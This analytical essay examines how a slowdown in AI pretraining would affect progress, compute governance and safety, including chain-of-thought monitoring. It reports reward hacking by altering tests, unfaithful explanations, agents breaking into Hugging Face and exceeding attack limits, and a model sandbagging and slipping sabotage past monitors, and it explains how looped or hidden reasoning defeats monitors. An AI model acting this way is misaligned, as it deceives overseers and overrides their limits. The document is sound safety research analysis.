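When u is 9%, L is 0.59 and progress is about 2.4 times as fast as outside inputs alone would make it. Halving the growth of those inputs would still halve the pace of progress, but if u rose to about 12% at the same time, L would reach 0.79 and progress would eventually return to its old pace. A modest increase in how useful AI is to researchers could therefore offset a large slowdown in compute. That increase would be harder if chips were scarce, because AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas.

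These results depend heavily on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If methods improve tenfold a year and research effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. If methods improve threefold but half of that comes from larger training runs, r is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 31%. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now, which would lower r. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anson Ho weighed the higher rate of progress against its dependence on scale and came to think an explosion was less likely than he had before, though still possible.

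Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts L between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI would speed up progress by only 11% to 25% and could not offset much of a slowdown. He points to the gap he found between benchmarks and real work, and to companies' need for exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI as well, just to maintain their present pace. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that the data are poor.

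One experiment supports his point about diminishing returns. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars, and returns fell much faster than they do for human researchers. AI may also improve only part of the work, which would produce a growth spurt that soon ends. If the cost of training is split equally between two processes and AI can improve only one, making that process 100 times cheaper cuts the total by slightly less than half, and further improvements to it save almost nothing.

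AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where software can check the result, without becoming equally good at work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a general one. It would offset a slowdown more in mathematics and programming than in the rest of the economy.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord shows that when AI systems help build their successors, growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time each cycle takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If designing, training and testing a successor always took at least a month, there could be no more than 12 generations a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and 12 generations a year might be far too many for safety researchers to study.

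How much automated AI research could help also depends on what has slowed. If data is scarce, AI systems could design new reinforcement learning tasks. If pretraining has stopped producing gains but chips are plentiful, companies could run many AI researchers and test their ideas. A chip shortage would be harder to overcome. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop that improves only software from loops that also improve chip designs or chip production. The last two could relieve the shortage, but they take longer because they require manufacturing new chips or building factories.

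## A shift from training compute to inference compute

Developers began to rely more on inference with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates that the first reasoning models took only about 1% more compute to train than the models they were built from, but that their best results took about 30 times as much inference compute. An early version of o3 used much more inference. Ord told 80,000 Hours that it wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one puzzle that his ten-year-old could solve in a couple of minutes.

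*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes two uses of the extra compute. Developers can use it at deployment, when a finished model works on someone's task, or during training, where the results of a model's long reasoning become training data for its successor. Ord expects them to do both. Inference at deployment would mostly make powerful AI arrive more gradually, whereas inference during training could make progress faster and harder for outsiders to see.

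### Fewer copies at first

The number of copies a developer can run when training ends limits how much the new model can do in its first weeks. If each task takes a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. The developer could instead run as many copies as before, each at a hundredth of the speed, but would get no more work done per day.

*Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 could run in parallel, each producing ten words a second. If each task required a hundred times as much inference, those copies would complete only as many tasks as 3,000 did before. This would reduce the danger from a hardware overhang, because a company with a new method could not immediately assign a huge AI workforce to its own research. A model that tried to act against its developers would also have fewer copies to do it with.

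The protection would be temporary. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. If each agent took a hundred times as long per task, together they would still do the work of 330,000 to 1.7 million of today's agents, although many companies share those chips. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power alone grew 2.6-fold. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would make up for a hundredfold increase in inference per task in about three years.

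### What the first human-level systems would cost

Ord estimates that inference compute has to grow 1,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, while the larger pretrained model would cost only ten times as much to run. Getting the same ability through inference therefore makes each use about 100 times as expensive as getting it through more pretraining.

If AI able to transform society is two such steps beyond GPT-4, a system that would have cost $1 an hour would instead cost $10,000 an hour. Few employers would replace their staff with it at that price, but safety researchers could study it and political leaders could see what was coming. Ord suggests a six-hour demonstration before the United Nations General Assembly, which would cost $6 million even at $1 million an hour. More people would start using the system as its price fell, instead of everyone getting it on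 launch day.

The benefit to safety research depends on who can pay. A thousand hours of testing at $10,000 an hour costs $10 million, which a government or a large AI company could afford but most university researchers could not. The developer could also use the system heavily before anyone else. Ord worries most that a company, or the government of the country it is based in, will run a model with a million times the usual inference compute on its own important work. A high price therefore delays mass use much more than use by the most powerful organisations.

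### How long the high price would last

Some AI agents already cost as much as people in 2025. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divides the cost of an agent's attempt at a task by the hours a person would need, and compares the result with the $120 an hour that METR's data give for a human software engineer. At their most economical, agents cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, but they cost far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half of them.

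METR measures the longest tasks a model can complete, with little regard to cost. In *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord points out that scores on such benchmarks may keep rising partly because developers spend more on inference. He calls his evidence on costs moderate. It covers only a few models and relies on METR's estimates of the prices of OpenAI's models, which may be several times too high.

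Longer tasks also cost more when people do them. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, therefore counts only a rise in cost relative to human labour as inference scaling. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 didn't involve such a rise, but it illustrates this with invented data. Ord's hourly cost figures already account for task length, and they still tend to be higher for models that can do longer tasks. His evidence on this point is better than Redwood's, but too limited to settle it.

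Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that new abilities can be expensive at first but argues that they soon become cheaper. It estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

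The saving comes partly from distillation, more concise reasoning, and continuing improvements in chips and the software that runs models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found, in a large set of benchmark prices, that the price of a given score had fallen very fast, but that much of the progress in the best scores had required more expensive models.

Ord mainly describes the price of a new ability at launch, while Epoch AI describes how that price changes afterwards. If a system starts at $10,000 an hour, it would reach an engineer's $120 an hour in a little under two years if its price fell tenfold a year, or almost three years if it fell fivefold a year. The world would have that long between the first demonstration and widespread use, provided the developer showed the system to outsiders when it first worked.

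If launch prices also keep rising, affordable AI will fall further behind the most advanced systems. For example, if the launch price per hour of work tripled every year while the price of any given ability fell tenfold a year, each year's new abilities would take about six months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. Affordable AI would then improve at about two-thirds of the pace of the most advanced systems.

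Prices may not keep falling this fast. Ord told 80,000 Hours that they will eventually reach a floor, which might still be too high for most tasks. Epoch AI notes that very small models may never become good general agents and that distilled models tend to be more brittle, so benchmarks may exaggerate the savings. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that such a shortage would raise the price of the most advanced models while most people switch to cheaper ones, which would soon match the abilities of today's best. A shortage would therefore keep the newest systems expensive for longer but do little to prevent wide use of current abilities.

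### Stolen and open weights

Anyone with a model's weights (its trained parameters) and enough chips can run the model. When most of the compute goes into training, a thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of that spending. If training compute levels off and inference compute per task grows a hundredfold, the thief still has to pay most of the cost of using the model widely. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's report, adds that the savings from skipping training would shrink about fourfold a year as chips and algorithms improve. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would also become less useful and less dangerous because their users would face the same running costs.

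This offers little protection against someone who needs only a few answers. An answer that ordinarily takes 1,000 tokens would take a million with a thousand times as much inference, which is still far less than a company uses to serve its customers. Ord gives the example of someone seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon. Extra inference could make more models good enough for that purpose, including models already published, which nobody can withdraw. Ord is unsure how much this adds to the danger, since an organisation with enough compute to improve a weak model enormously could perhaps have trained a better one itself.

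Evidence from 2026 suggests that inference scaling reduces the danger from mass use less than Ord expected. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. It also reported that the chips that could run up to 171 million frontier-model agents could run billions of agents based on efficient open models. Inference costs therefore need not prevent large-scale use of open models. Distillation also puts some of the benefit of expensive reasoning back into the weights, which makes them worth stealing again, so inference scaling is a poor reason for a developer to relax its security.

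### Watching compute that is spread out

Training works best when the chips are close together, but a company can run a finished model in many places. Scaling up inference would therefore reduce the need for huge amounts of power at a single site. The government would also lose some influence. Officials could no longer count on finding new frontier models by watching the largest data centres, and offering faster approval for power plants would give companies less reason to cooperate. Ord also expects export controls on chips to become less effective.

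Intensive use of a model on a single internal project would be especially hard to notice, because giving one project a million times the normal amount of inference per user takes only as much compute as serving a million ordinary users. If a company gave every user that much, its demand for chips would make this obvious.

But many sites may still have few owners. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A government could require those companies to identify their largest customers, though it would still be hard to tell what the customers were doing. Such rules would also have to cover more than the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that others use much of the world's supply,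 so someone with stolen weights would have other places to run them.

The change in costs could also increase the number of developers. Software companies can sell extra copies at almost no cost, which favours a few large firms. If most of the cost of AI comes from running it, smaller developers can compete more easily. That would make it harder for one company to gain overwhelming power, but more companies would have to agree before the industry could slow down.

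### A small model above a large threshold

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California's law and a now-rescinded US executive order use 10^26. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below all of these thresholds, might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference compute.

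Forethought gives the rule of thumb behind this. Each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. Ten thousand is four tenfold increases, so the model's effective exponent is

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

which is close to 27. The rule is rough. Ord cites evidence that ten times the inference can replace between three and ten times the pretraining, which would put the model anywhere from about 10^26 to 10^28. Even the lowest figure is ten times the European threshold. With the 0.7 rule, about 27 times more inference would be enough to reach 10^25.

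Adding deployment compute to the total would not solve the problem. Ord calculates that deployment uses about as much compute as pretraining once a model has generated as many tokens as it was trained on. Suppose the small model was trained on two trillion tokens, and using 10,000 times more inference compute lengthens its answers from 1,000 tokens to 10 million. It could give about 200,000 of these answers before deployment compute matched pretraining compute, so someone who wanted only a few dangerous answers would barely increase the total.

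The example assumes that the model can make good use of so much inference. Many methods stop improving beyond some amount of inference, and raising that limit takes substantial research. Forethought doubts that a GPT-4-level model could have used most of a 100,000-fold increase. But developers have been raising the limit, and o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. Ord's February 2025 version said that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach, but by October he said only that inference scaling complicated it. Larger models benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the thresholds.

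### Turning inference into training

A developer can also use reasoning that takes a lot of inference compute to make training data. A model might write thousands of proofs or programs, test them and keep the best for pretraining the next model. Ord notes that the web still holds about 30 times as much unused text as developers used to pretrain GPT-4, which suggests that developers mainly lack high-quality data. If model-generated data can fill that gap, developers can resume scaling up pretraining.

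Repeating the process many times could have a much larger effect. In iterated distillation and amplification, a developer amplifies a model by giving it more inference compute, then distils the improved performance into a new model that needs less. The new model becomes the starting point for the next round.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go in 2017, shows how this works:

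1. The first network knew nothing about Go. It looked at a board, estimated which moves a good player would choose and predicted who would win.
2. A search program used the network to look many moves ahead, consulting it thousands of times. This made its play much better but also much slower.
3. The improved player completed 25,000 games against itself.
4. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had favoured and the winners of the games. The network could then play better without any search.
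5. The new network guided the next round of searches, which produced still better games to learn from.

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. Its performance levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, when the network could no longer get much better at predicting the results of its own search. Ord calculates that this took about 1,160 rounds, or one every 50 minutes.

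AlphaGo Zero's final rating was 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of winning of about ten to one. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, and the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without any search, AlphaGo Zero's final network still reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional. The inference used in training had therefore produced a strong player that needed very little inference to run.

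A language model trained this way would lose most of the safety benefits of relying on inference compute at deployment. It would be cheap to run, so its developer could use many copies as soon as training ended. Its weights would contain the results of all that computation, which would make them well worth stealing. Outsiders would also lose the chance to study the model during an early period when it was too expensive to be widely available.

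Progress made by using inference in training could also be hidden. This inference counts towards the EU's compute threshold, but Ord notes that the oversight applies only when a company puts the model on the European market. A company could go through many rounds of this training internally while the public used a much weaker model. Governments would not know whether progress was accelerating or whether they needed to take emergency measures, and the eventual release would be more of a shock.

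Ord doesn't claim that the process will work for language models. It might level off quickly, require larger models each time, take too many rounds or need years of engineering. By October 2025 he knew of no company that had used it successfully on a language model, which he took as a reason for doubt. Go also has an advantage over most useful work, because its rules always determine who won. Mathematics and programming often allow similar checks. For a legal argument or strategic advice, more reasoning might produce a more persuasive mistake, which the next model would learn. Ord accepts that the process might produce superhuman ability in only a few fields.

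Some later evidence is consistent with part of this process. Epoch AI describes distilling a strong model's reasoning into cheaper models as one way that costs fall. It also reports that models' abilities without written reasoning seem to be growing exponentially. Repeated distillation could contribute to that growth, but so could larger models. None of this evidence shows a language model improving through hundreds of rounds, as AlphaGo Zero did.

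METR's review of Anthropic from August to October 2026, as summarised by Globaia, is better evidence that progress inside a company can speed up without outsiders being able to measure it. The review used internal data, staff interviews and test scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thinks AI-assisted research explains most of the acceleration. This research is slower and less automatic than AlphaGo Zero's training, but METR still needed Anthropic's internal records to make even a rough estimate of the change.

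## Whether the successor to pretraining would be harder to make safe

Researchers developed most of today's safety methods for language models, which first learn by imitating human text. If pretraining stops producing worthwhile gains, developers will rely more on other ways of building AI. Some people think this would be bad for safety even if it slowed progress, because they expect the successors to language models to be more dangerous at the same level of ability.

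### The case for language models

*307th's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forum post, argues that the world was lucky to get language models because they learned to talk, and absorbed much of what people know and value, long before they were capable enough to take over. Developers can therefore give a model examples of good behaviour and let it generalise, instead of defining good behaviour formally. They can also ask a partly trained model whether its training seems to be instilling bad drives, before those drives become deeply rooted.

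Pretraining's goal is another reason for optimism, because it rewards accurate prediction regardless of what the text might cause someone to do. A pretrained model can imitate a schemer, since people have written about schemers, but its training never rewarded it for making a scheme succeed.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why some of the model's reasoning is also readable. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, in which information moves only upward through a fixed stack of layers. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than the stack allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in. A model that can do 100 sequential steps per token, for example, would have to write at least 1,000 tokens to complete a calculation with 100,000 sequential steps. People can usually understand this chain of thought because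 pretraining taught the model to use words much as people do.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. A policy expert quoted in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) said that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

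Korbak and colleagues call the safeguard fragile because a model needs to write out its reasoning only on hard tasks. It often does so on easier tasks anyway, but training could change that, and some dangerous acts may not need much reasoning.

The rest of the case has weak points too. A model can use its knowledge of human values to manipulate people as well as to help them. Leading models are also no longer mainly imitators. By 2025 xAI seemed to be using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so the useful comparison is between today's systems, which combine the two, and systems that rely less on imitation.

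### Heavier reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking, because the scoring rule only approximates what developers want. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard programming task, and software grades each attempt by running tests. In 10 attempts the model solves the problem, and in 40 it alters the tests so that any program passes. All 50 get full marks, so 80% of the attempts that training reinforces are cheating. The problem is worst when real solutions are rare, as they are on the hard tasks that developers need for training once a model has mastered the easy ones.

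In February 2026 Anthropic undid three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after finding unwanted behaviour, according to HotNews.ro, which relays reporting by Axios. A later internal review flagged problems in more than 10% of the model's active training environments, including opportunities to cheat and incorrectly set up tasks. The figure counts flawed environments, not cheating, but it suggests that even a leading developer struggles to write scoring rules without loopholes.

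Similar behaviour can appear outside training. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face and concluded in August 2026 that its main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models simulated hacking tasks with limits on what they were allowed to attack. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra broke those limits and completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others use, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often acknowledged the limits in its reasoning and went ahead anyway, though it did so much less often when AISI spelled them out. Both cases are what one would expect from training that rewards results, though neither proves that reinforcement learning was the cause.

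Rewarding results can also make a model's explanations less honest. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, and the models often wrote false arguments for those answers. The 25% and 39% figures may exaggerate the problem, because Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape a model's written steps without the model naming it. For some models, other measures counted more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations as faithful.

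OpenAI's studies have produced conflicting results on whether more reinforcement learning helps models disguise their reasoning. The company measures controllability, which is how often a model can follow an instruction about its chain of thought, such as to avoid the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. Low controllability is reassuring because a model that cannot avoid a word on request will probably struggle to hide a plan.

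In March 2026, OpenAI and university researchers found that reinforcement learning reduced models' ability to control their chain of thought by more than a factor of ten (The Decoder, *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*). By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had concluded that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase this ability. The effect may depend on the model or the kind of training, so developers can't assume that a shift to reinforcement learning will leave the chain of thought trustworthy.

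### Reasoning in internal states

A model can also do more of its reasoning without writing anything down. An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once. A looped transformer passes it through some or all of the same layers several times before writing the next token. If a stack of L layers runs T times, its effective depth is

L × T

so a 48-layer model that loops four times can do as many sequential steps per token as an ordinary model with 192 layers. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a construction in which each written token summarises several consecutive steps and the steps in between stay in the model's internal state. If each token covers ten steps, a monitor sees only a tenth of them.

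Other designs skip the text and feed the model's internal numbers directly into its next step. This can be more efficient because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, whereas the internal state contains thousands of numbers. Researchers call reasoning in this form "neuralese".

Companies have a strong reason to adopt such methods because they can cut costs. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on a company's output.

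*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tests how looping affects the monitoring of a model's chain of thought. The researchers used Ouro, a family of small looped models that can run with different numbers of loops. On some tasks, they gave a model the correct answer to a question, presented as the user's guess, and told it not to reveal that it had used the guess. Another model then judged whether the chain of thought showed that the first model had used it.

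The score adjusts for questions the model would have answered correctly without the guess. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time without the guess and 80% with it. The guess then accounts for half of its correct answers. If the monitor detects reliance on the guess in 30% of its correct answers, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

When the smaller Ouro model ran eight loops instead of four, its monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science, and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. It stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. Adding loops can therefore hide reasoning, but looped models are not necessarily harder to monitor overall than ordinary ones. The two Ouro models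 have only 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently.

Researchers can recover some of what the text no longer shows. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes work with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. One probe detected misaligned reasoning in a model with a deliberately planted flaw, even when the model's output looked fine. Other researchers have trained a decoder to translate internal states into text, or have partly reconstructed the steps of mathematical reasoning. These tools are promising, but a probe finds only what its designers trained it to find, whereas a person reading text may notice something unexpected.

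### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

Models' written reasoning became less informative in 2026 even though they were still language models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past OpenAI's internal monitors.

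When its chain of thought ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed 60.9% of instructions about how to reason. GPT-5.6 Sol followed 16.1% of them, and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. Six months earlier, OpenAI had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Financial Express also reports that some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning.

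More encouragingly, OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary text, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But if the monitors relied partly on the chain of thought, fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or just less visible misbehaviour. Greater control over reasoning also doesn't prove an intention to deceive. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more of such control were no better at evading monitors.

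The cause is disputed. The Information reported that Astra used looped layers, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny it. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes his reply that Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". At twice the depth, a calculation that took 1,000 tokens of writing would take 500, so hard problems would still leave a substantial written record. Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Several experts Kahn interviewed worried more about other companies copying the technique and taking it further than about Astra itself.

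In OpenAI's November study, models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without writing, which supports the view that capability is part of the cause. Perplexity expresses a model's loss as the number of equally likely tokens it is in effect choosing between. If pretraining continues to succeed, models will need to write out less of their reasoning.

A pretraining stall could therefore slow one cause of the decline. According to HotNews.ro, Pachocki has proposed that developers agree not to pass certain thresholds, based partly on how well a model predicts text, until researchers have better ways to monitor AI. A technical limit on pretraining might have a similar effect without an agreement.

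What developers do instead would matter more. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model with a shorter one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more compute. If good data runs out while chips are plentiful, developers will have enough compute for longer written reasoning. If chips are scarce, looped layers and shorter reasoning become more attractive, so a chip shortage could be worse for monitoring than a data shortage.

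Developers may also be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information:

information in the reasoning = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning

If two answers are equally likely and the reasoning always reveals which one will follow, the reasoning provides one bit of information about the answer. The method improved monitorability in three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and also helped with unaltered models. But a false argument for an answer can predict that answer as well as an honest one, so the method may not reveal why a model chose it.

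### World models and brain-like designs

A larger break would come from designs that do not start with human text. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* names Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, among the sceptics who think language models were a wrong turn. LeCun proposes an AI that learns largely from video and other sensory data. It would build a world model, which predicts how the important features of a situation will change instead of predicting every pixel. It would then choose the action whose predicted result scores best on objectives set by its designers.

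Byrnes expects a design closer to the brain, in which a large learning system acquires its knowledge from experience and a much smaller built-in system supplies the rewards that shape its behaviour. Byrnes also expects this design to need little compute. If so, it would remove an advantage that 307th sees in language models, which is that their high cost limits how many groups can compete and how quickly they can progress.

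Both designs depend on a reward or objective that people have to specify, which brings back the problem of defining good behaviour. Researchers have put far more effort into making reinforcement learning agents powerful than into designing rewards that would make them safe. Such a system might also become good at planning before it could discuss its plans or understand what people object to. Developers could add a language model, but its explanations might not match what the planner was doing.

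Some current safety methods would transfer much better than others:

| Safety method | Heavier reinforcement learning | Reasoning in internal states | World-model or brain-like design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Works unless the model learns to disguise it | Shows only the steps the model writes down | May have nothing to read |
| Training on examples of good behaviour | Works, but competes with rewards for results | Should still work | Depends on how well the system understands people |
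| Probing internal states | Works, with new probes for each model | Works in small experiments | Same idea, but researchers would have to learn what the states mean |
| Testing behaviour | Works unless the model recognises the test | Same limit | Same limit, with new tests for a new kind of system |
| Restricting access and monitoring actions | Works | Works | Works |

Safety methods transfer best when they do not depend on knowing how the system reasons. Methods that depend on language are the most at risk. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) acknowledges that its approach works only if the most advanced AI systems continue to resemble language models with readable reasoning, or if developers can train another model to translate the systems' reasoning.

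### Why a successor might be safer

A successor could be easier to make safe than language models in some ways. A commenter replying to 307th's post points out that language models, like deep neural networks generally, are unusually opaque, and that older AI based on explicit rules and symbols would be much easier to analyse. LeCun's design would also keep prediction, objectives and planning in separate parts, whereas a language model mixes knowledge and goals in the same parameters. Engineers could compare the world model's predictions with what happened, read the objectives, and change one part without retraining the others.

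This advantage would be only partial. The world model would be a neural network, probably as hard to interpret as today's models. Engineers could also read an objective without realising what it leaves out, as developers now write scoring rules without noticing the loopholes. No modular system yet has the abilities of a frontier language model, so nobody knows whether the modules would stay separate as developers tried to make such a system competitive.

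If language models levelled off while their successor was still weak, researchers could study the successor before it became dangerous. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* warns against relying on that weakness for long, since 10 or 20 years is enough time to invent, refine and scale up techniques that barely exist today. Large stocks of unused chips could make that period much shorter.

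Existing language models could help people monitor the new system, but they might miss many violations. When AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, the monitor missed 19% of them. When it could also read the full chain of thought, it missed 51%. OpenAI gave neither the number of cases nor an explanation, according to Exame. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they would otherwise have missed. AISI suspects that models from the same family share blind spots, so a language model might share fewer of them with a very different system, but it might also understand that system less well.

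### What evidence would settle the question

The strongest test would compare systems with the same abilities but different designs. Researchers could plant the same kinds of misbehaviour in each and measure how often monitors catch it. Wang and colleagues did something similar with small models. A developer would need to repeat it at frontier scale, because outsiders rarely have access to two frontier models that differ mainly in design.

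A developer could train copies of one pretrained model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, then give them tasks with deliberate loopholes unlike those in training. If cheating increased with the amount of reinforcement learning even after the developer had fixed the flaws in the training environments, a shift away from pretraining would be bad for safety. If cheating did not increase, the main problem would be careless scoring rules, which money and attention can fix.

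Tests of hidden reasoning should measure the hardest tasks a model can complete without writing out its reasoning. Chain-of-thought monitoring can provide strong assurance only while those tasks are easier than the tasks that could cause serious harm.

The most important evidence about the safety of world models and brain-like systems would be the order in which their abilities appear. A system that understood human instructions and objections before it could make long plans would keep much of what makes language models comparatively safe. If it learned to plan first, developers could do little to make it safe beyond restricting what it could access.

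## Early warning when trends stop being predictable

Safety tests take time to design and run, and so do the safeguards a developer needs if the tests find something dangerous. Regular progress has helped developers judge how much time they have. In their frontier safety frameworks, the published rules that tie tests and safeguards to a model's capabilities, developers use trends to decide how often to test, how far below a dangerous level to set an alarm, and when safeguards have to be ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these frameworks have also served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

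Slower progress would give developers more time between a warning and the danger if it stayed regular, but irregular progress could give them less, even if it were slower on average.

### Test intervals in two companies' rules

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also committed to testing every three months to catch gains from better tools and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

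A model could still pass a dangerous level between two tests, so Anthropic added a buffer. It aimed to set the alarm about a sixfold increase in effective compute below that level. A model that fell just short of triggering the alarm at one test would then still be below the dangerous level at the next, with a 1.5-fold margin left while the tests ran. At the twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute that Forethought reported, the fourfold increase between tests takes nearly seven months, and the 1.5-fold margin lasts about two.

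Anthropic relaxed these rules in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), testing every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones, so the company extended the interval to six months. It kept the fourfold trigger but dropped the sixfold buffer, because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

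The trigger depended on a scaling curve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls effective compute a "scaling-trend-based metric". Effective compute has grown K-fold if a pretrained model improves on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute. The metric works only while the baseline's curve keeps its shape. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, a fourfold increase in compute cuts error by about 7%. If the curve flattened to an exponent of 0.01, the same cut would take about a thousand times the compute. Two developers could then measure the same improvement as a fourfold or a thousandfold increase in effective compute, depending on which curve they used.

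The definition also covers only pretraining. Anthropic measured improvements made after pretraining by elapsed time because it had no metric for them. As growth moves to reinforcement learning and inference, more of the progress is therefore covered only by the six-month rule.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the version in force since July, which has no compute multiple, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

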